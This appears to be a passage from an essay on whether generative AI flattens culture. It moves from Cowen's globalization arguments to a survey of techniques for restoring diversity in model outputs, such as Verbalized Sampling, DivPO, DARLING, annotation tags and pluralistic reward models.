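These arguments all concern individuals, whereas complaints about cultural flattening are often about groups. The economist Cowen studied a similar complaint about globalization in *Creative Destruction* (2002). In his essay in The Wilson Quarterly's *The Fate of Culture*, he distinguishes variety within a society from variety across societies and points out that trade often moves them in opposite directions. When one country exports a new kind of art to another, people in the receiving country have more to choose from, but the two countries become more alike. Cowen says societies become "commonly diverse" as a result (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2012).

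Suppose one country has musical traditions A and B, and another has C and D. The table counts equally popular traditions and measures the difference between countries by dividing the total number of traditions by the number within each country.

| What people in both countries end up with | Variety within each country | Difference between countries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D | 2 → 4 | 2 → 1 | 4 → 4 |
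| A and B only | 2 → 2 | 2 → 1 | 4 → 2 |
| A only | 2 → 1 | 2 → 1 | 4 → 1 |

The countries become equally alike in every row, so evidence that cultures are converging doesn't by itself show that anyone has fewer options. Cowen's defence of trade fits the first row, where everyone gains two traditions and none disappears. In the second row, nobody has fewer options than before, but C and D are gone, and only one country has lost its own music.

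Someone may complain about flattening because they have fewer options or because a tradition has lost what made it distinct. The people who lose options are mainly users whose taste is far from the pooled standard, and a more varied model or a good per-user model would address their complaint.

Losing a tradition first hurts the people who practise it, who may find less demand for their work and fewer successors. It also hurts members of the group who recognize themselves in the tradition, and outsiders and later generations who might have learned from it. People whose tradition is already close to the standard lose very little, unlike the Indian writers whose essays moved toward American style.

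Giving every user what they like won't necessarily preserve a cultural tradition. If writers gladly accept suggestions that make a festival sound like any other, descriptions that only they could have given will become rarer, even though every user is satisfied. Personalization would help only if users' preferences favoured the tradition strongly enough and the model could still produce it well.

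### The reply from cultural mixing

Cowen answers critics of globalization by arguing that cultures have always mixed and renewed themselves. He claims that the steel bands of Trinidad, Indian handweaving and the music of Zaire are livelier than ever, largely because of trade. Trinidadian musicians made their instruments from discarded oil drums, an imported industrial product, so protecting the island's music from outside influence would have prevented a tradition that now seems purely local.

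He also argues that if it is good for cultures to differ from each other now, it should also be good for a culture to differ from its own past (quoted in DBx, 2024). He says that trade speeds up change and brings each generation new cultural goods (quoted in Cafe Hayek, 2017). By this measure, a tradition that never changes adds nothing to variety over time, however distinctive it is.

This is a good reply to anyone who objects to change as such, but it is less convincing as a general defence of convergence. In a review titled *Rootless Cosmopolites of the World, Unite!* (2003), a blogger was half-convinced and complained that Cowen never defines cultural diversity. The examples also leave out traditions that trade may have ended, where a critic would expect to find the harm.

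Mixing also needs separate traditions. Four traditions can form six pairs, two can form only one, and a single tradition can form none. Much of the mixing that Cowen admires drew on styles that had long developed apart, so one generation can produce many new combinations but leave the next with fewer separate styles to mix.

A generative model could help with this mixing by combining two styles on request for someone who has access to neither tradition. But preference training doesn't reward a combination for being new. So Cowen's reply applies to generative models only to the extent that people use them to make things neither tradition had before, and that musicians, weavers and writers keep working in ways they didn't learn from a model.

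## Trials of designs between one style and one model per person

Researchers have proposed designs between one standard for everyone and a private standard for each user, because the first threatens the differences that make conversation about art worthwhile and the second threatens the works that people have in common. A developer can make one shared model's output more varied, train a few models for a whole population, or give each user a personal model that sometimes departs from their profile.

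### Asking one model for several answers

The simplest remedy is to change the prompt. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a chatbot asked five times to "Tell me a joke about coffee" gives the same joke each time. With their method, Verbalized Sampling, a single prompt requests five jokes and the probability of each, and the user or a program then picks one.

Asking a tuned model for several responses with their probabilities works because the model tends to give the most typical response to a request. A request for one joke tends to produce a familiar joke, while a request for several jokes with probabilities tends to produce a varied set. Zhang and colleagues argue that this set approximates the range the base model learned. In creative writing, the method made output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct prompting did and raised human evaluators' scores by 25.7%. It recovered about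 two-thirds of the base model's diversity. Asking for too many responses at once lowered their quality.

The probabilities may add little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the original Verbalized Sampling prompt with a plain request for all the answers a model could give to simple questions. When GPT-4o gave up to 100 answers, the plain request covered 92.8% of the possible answers and Verbalized Sampling covered 77.6%. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%. Much of the benefit probably comes from writing several answers in one reply, where each new answer can depend on the earlier ones. Results for stories may differ from these results for short answers.

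A list gives each person more to choose from, but it doesn't necessarily make people's choices differ. If everyone who wants a story gets the same five plots instead of one, users can differ only in which plot they pick. People tend to take whatever is at the top of a list, so many might still end up with the same plot.

### Training on good answers that are rare

Training can make a model's single replies more varied, so that users don't have to ask for a list. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changes which pairs of answers DPO learns from. Ordinary DPO contrasts the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. The paper's method, DivPO, selects a group of high-scoring answers and a group of low-scoring ones. If scores run from 0 to 10 and the developer sets the margin at 30%, the high group contains answers scoring 7 or more and the low group those scoring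 3 or less. DivPO then trains the model toward the most unusual answer in the high group and away from the most common answer in the low group.

In one test, models had to invent a person with a name, a birthplace and a job. GPT-4o named only 38 different occupations in 10,000 attempts. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters did better than GPT-4o even before further training, and DivPO improved it a great deal. When the models trained on their own fresh output, an average of 54% of the details were unique after DivPO, compared with 9% after ordinary DPO, with no loss in a reward model's score.

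The gains were smaller for stories. When asked for five keywords to go with a story title, DivPO produced 74.6% more distinct words than DPO, but its quality score was 6.4% lower. Lanchantin and colleagues then had the original Llama model write paragraph-long stories from these keywords. At the same setting, the stories contained 15% more distinct words than those written from DPO's keywords and scored 2% lower. At the loosest setting, they contained 30% more distinct words and scored 7% lower. Stories can also repeat a plot in different words, which a word count can miss.

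These tests measure quality by the score from a pooled reward model. A story that a fifth of readers love and everyone else dislikes would get a low score, so it would never enter DivPO's high group, however unusual it was. DivPO therefore spreads output more evenly over what the average rater likes, but offers little to people whose taste is far from the average.

### Rewarding quality and difference together

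*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes DARLING, a method that multiplies an answer's quality score by a score for how much it differs from other answers to the same prompt. DARLING uses a classifier trained on human judgements to determine whether two answers are essentially the same.

Suppose a model writes four jokes about programming. Two use the same pun on "bug" and have quality scores of 0.9. The other two are each unique and score 0.7 and 0.2. Each bug joke differs from two of the other three, so its reward is 0.9 × 2/3, or 0.6. The unique jokes keep their full scores, so the good one now gets the highest reward and the bad one still gets very little. This resembles paying human writers for originality, except that each joke is compared only with the model's other attempts.

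The table compares DARLING with other training methods on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which had already been post-trained. Language models judged the quality of the answers.

| Further training | Distinct answers per prompt | Win rate on general requests | Creative-writing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.28 | 31.9% | 636 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 2.08 | 48.7% | 659 |
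| DivPO | 4.34 | 43.5% | 639 |
| DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% | 905 |

Ordinary training eliminated more than half of the distinct answers, while DARLING kept them all and also produced the best-rated text. Li and colleagues suggest that a model that tries more kinds of answers during training finds better ones. The result is encouraging, but another language model scored the creative writing using a written rubric, and DARLING's largest advantages were in originality and avoiding clichés, which human readers might care less about.

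### Keeping the base model's choice of subject

All these methods try to undo a loss of variety during or after tuning. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, try to prevent it by separating what a text is about from how well the model writes it. During the base model's training, they put short tags before each passage, naming things such as its topic, setting and characters. The model learns to write the tags and then a matching passage. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns from the example answers but not from their tags, so it still chooses subjects much as the base model does.

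Given the opening "Once upon a time", an ordinarily tuned model wrote about a girl named Alice with a heart as vast as the ocean. A model trained with tags first generated a location (Baghdad) and a character (Mir Hussein), then wrote a story that used the name. Across many stories, training the largest model tested (2.5 billion parameters) with tags closed about 85% of the gap in diversity between the ordinarily tuned model and the base model. It averaged 62.3% accuracy on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 62.4% after ordinary tuning.

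The main drawback is that a developer has to add the tags from the beginning of training. When Springer and colleagues introduced them only at fine-tuning, in a model with 1 billion parameters, most of the benefit disappeared. They also ended training after supervised fine-tuning, so later training with a pooled reward model might still narrow the range of subjects. They found that asking ordinary tuned models for several stories at once didn't close the gap with the base model, which suggests that prompting alone isn't enough.

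Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026), in *CreativityNeuro*, alter a trained model without training it further. They find the weights that matter most for prompts like "Surprise me" but not for prompts like "Be precise", and multiply them by a chosen factor. Across two tasks, 720 people rated output from this method or a rival one alongside ordinary output. When the task was to suggest unusual uses for everyday objects, the altered models scored 0.36 standard deviations higher on originality and 0.43 higher on surprise, but lower on usefulness. That trade might be welcome in a poem, but a suggested use clearly fails if nobody could carry it out.

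### A few reward models for a whole population

A more varied shared model still uses one standard of quality. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces that standard with a small set of reward models whose weighted votes match the split among raters. If 60% of raters prefer a photograph to an ink drawing, reward models with 60% of the total weight should too. The training procedure fits one reward model to the recorded percentages, then adds others to correct the remaining error, adjusting the weights after each addition. It does not require a record of who cast which vote.

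The team tested this on four datasets, three with human votes and one with scores from other models. In many cases, two to four reward models matched the splits better than any single model that always sides with one answer, and adding more than about six helped little. The single model is a weak baseline, because one that always sides with the photograph is off by 40 percentage points on a 60/40 vote. An ordinary pooled reward model can represent the same split through the gap between its scores. The set adds several definite standards, each of which could train its own generative model.

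These standards may not match any reader's taste. Suppose half of all readers prefer sad endings and half prefer long sentences. These could be the same readers, or the readers who like sad endings could be the ones who like short sentences. The percentages are the same in both cases, so the procedure could produce a reward model for a combination that no reader wants. It could also treat careless votes as a minority taste.

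Halpern and colleagues describe three ways to use the resulting models. A system that shows one output from every model widens each user's options. One that picks a model at random for each request also widens the range a user sees over time, but will often miss that user's taste. A system that assigns each user the best-fitting model makes users more distinct from one another, but may narrow what each of them sees. The team didn't test any of these with users.

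### The trouble with groups

Another approach is to group raters by traits such as age and country, or by how they voted, and fit a reward model to each group. Halpern and colleagues object that preferences change with the situation, that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and that small groups provide too little data. Higashi's findings support them. Age and sex hardly predicted taste in art, and a group that matches someone's taste in pictures may not match their taste in clothes.

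Higashi also found no sharp divisions in taste, so any boundary between groups is partly arbitrary. If preferences for ornament follow a bell curve and a developer divides people at the midpoint, the two groups' averages lie 0.8 standard deviations on either side of it. About 31% of people are within 0.4 standard deviations of the midpoint, and a pooled model would suit them better than their own group's model.

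A system with two group models also has to guess which group a new user belongs to. If users split 60/40, it has to place more than 60% of them correctly to do better than always using the majority's model, and reward models that learn from a few choices don't always reach that accuracy.

When people join a community by choice, no one has to guess which group they belong to. A fan-fiction site or a regional craft association could collect its own ratings and use them to train a model that members know is theirs. This seems the most promising kind of group model for anyone worried about cultural flattening, because it could preserve differences between traditions that a single standard based on everyone's ratings erases. Members would also share a style they could discuss. But the model could make their tastes more alike, and even fans of a single musical genre already differ a good deal in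 what they like.

### A jury that chooses one work

Freedman proposes Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment, which uses personal reward models to choose a single output for everyone. A language model writes several varied candidates, a jury of these reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks one. As in LoRe, each reward model is a set of weights on shared rewards.

The choice of rule can decide whether a distinctive work or a compromise wins. Suppose a jury ranks three stories like this.

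| Share of the jury | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | A | C | B |
| 35% | B | C | A |
| 25% | C | A | B |

Story A has the most first choices and wins an instant runoff, in which C drops out and its votes pass to A. But C beats each of the others in a direct vote and wins the Borda count, the rule that ordinary preference training follows. A developer who dislikes bland compromises could use an instant runoff, where adding near-copies of a story doesn't change the result, but 35% of this jury would then get their least favourite story.

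Freedman found much the same division in an experiment. She simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries and had juries of 30 of them choose answers to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. When the jurors all came from one century, four voting rules usually produced the same answer. With mixed juries, the four rules produced the same answer to only one of the three questions. The reward models, each fitted to 20 comparisons, ranked the two answers in a pair as the simulated people would have 86% to 91% of the time. That is nearly the best case, because the simulated people's preferences fit the reward models' built-in assumptions exactly.

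A jury suits work that many people have to share, such as a mural or a book cover. It can keep up with fashion if the developer regularly replaces jurors. But it gives a whole audience the same result, so it doesn't serve people whose taste differs from the majority's.

### Personal models that look outside the profile

The remaining designs start from a per-user model and try to stop it from narrowing the user's taste. The simplest adds a control over variety. Personalized agents mostly failed to reproduce how much variety different people like, and a control would let users set this for themselves. Some of the methods above already contain one. With Verbalized Sampling, a user can ask for only answers below a stated probability, and Zhang and colleagues found that lower limits gave more varied output. A service could also let users edit the tags in Springer and colleagues' method or raise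 the factor in *CreativityNeuro*. These last two controls are only possibilities so far, and any control over variety helps only the people who think to use it.

A system can instead reserve a fixed share of its output for things outside the profile, and the result depends heavily on what it puts there. Suppose Anna's profile produces only ink drawings and Ben's only photographs, and the system reserves one picture in five for something else. The table gives the effective number of styles.

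| The fifth picture | Within-person diversity | Distinctiveness | Aggregate diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the user's own profile | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| In the other user's style | 1.65 | 1.21 | 2 |
| In one new style for both users | 1.65 | 1.74 | 2.87 |
| In a different new style for each | 1.65 | 2 | 3.30 |

Each kind of exploration widens the individual's range equally, but filling the extra place with styles other users already get removes much of the difference between people. New styles that vary from user to user avoid this loss. Because people often like a style more after seeing it repeatedly, the system should probably also show an unfamiliar style several times instead of a new one each time.

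The evidence for this design is indirect and mixed. Moderate errors helped the listeners in Knight's simulations, but the model of Netflix viewing predicted little benefit from recommending random titles. Users could skip unfamiliar pictures too.

Borrowing another person's profile is a less random way to explore, because the profile is already a coherent taste. The PAMELA experiment came close to testing this. Its six raters liked pictures tuned to another participant almost as much as pictures tuned to themselves, so a borrowed profile may reduce the user's enjoyment only slightly. The experiment didn't measure whether the raters' own taste widened. If everybody borrowed from the same few popular users, people would also become more alike.

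### How the designs compare

Most of these trials measured a model's output, and few involved people. Human evaluators scored text from Verbalized Sampling and *CreativityNeuro*, and six people compared pictures made with borrowed profiles. Automated judges or reward models rated the quality of output from DivPO, DARLING and the annotation method. In the table, "untested" means none of the trials above measured the effect, and any direction beside it is only a prediction.

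| Design | Within-person diversity | Distinctiveness | Aggregate diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized Sampling | Wider options in each reply; effect on choices untested | Untested | Up in model output |
| DivPO, DARLING and annotations | Untested, probably up over many requests | Untested | Up in model output, compared with ordinary training |
| *CreativityNeuro* | Untested | Untested | Up in model output |
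| Pairwise calibrated rewards | Untested, up if users see every model's output | Untested, up if each user gets a matching model | Untested, probably up |
| Group or community models | Untested, may fall | Untested, probably up between groups | Untested, probably up |
| Jury of personal reward models | Untested | Untested, probably down | Untested, probably down |
| Personal model with a share from outside the profile | Untested, probably up | Untested, depends on what fills the share | Untested, probably level or up |
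| Borrowed profiles | Untested, probably up | Untested, down if many borrow the same one | Untested |

A company with many users could fill much of this table by running one trial that randomly assigns people to several of these designs for some months and records which outputs they keep. Measuring aggregate diversity would need particular care, because people in different groups may see and copy one another's work. Assigning whole communities instead of individuals would reduce that problem.
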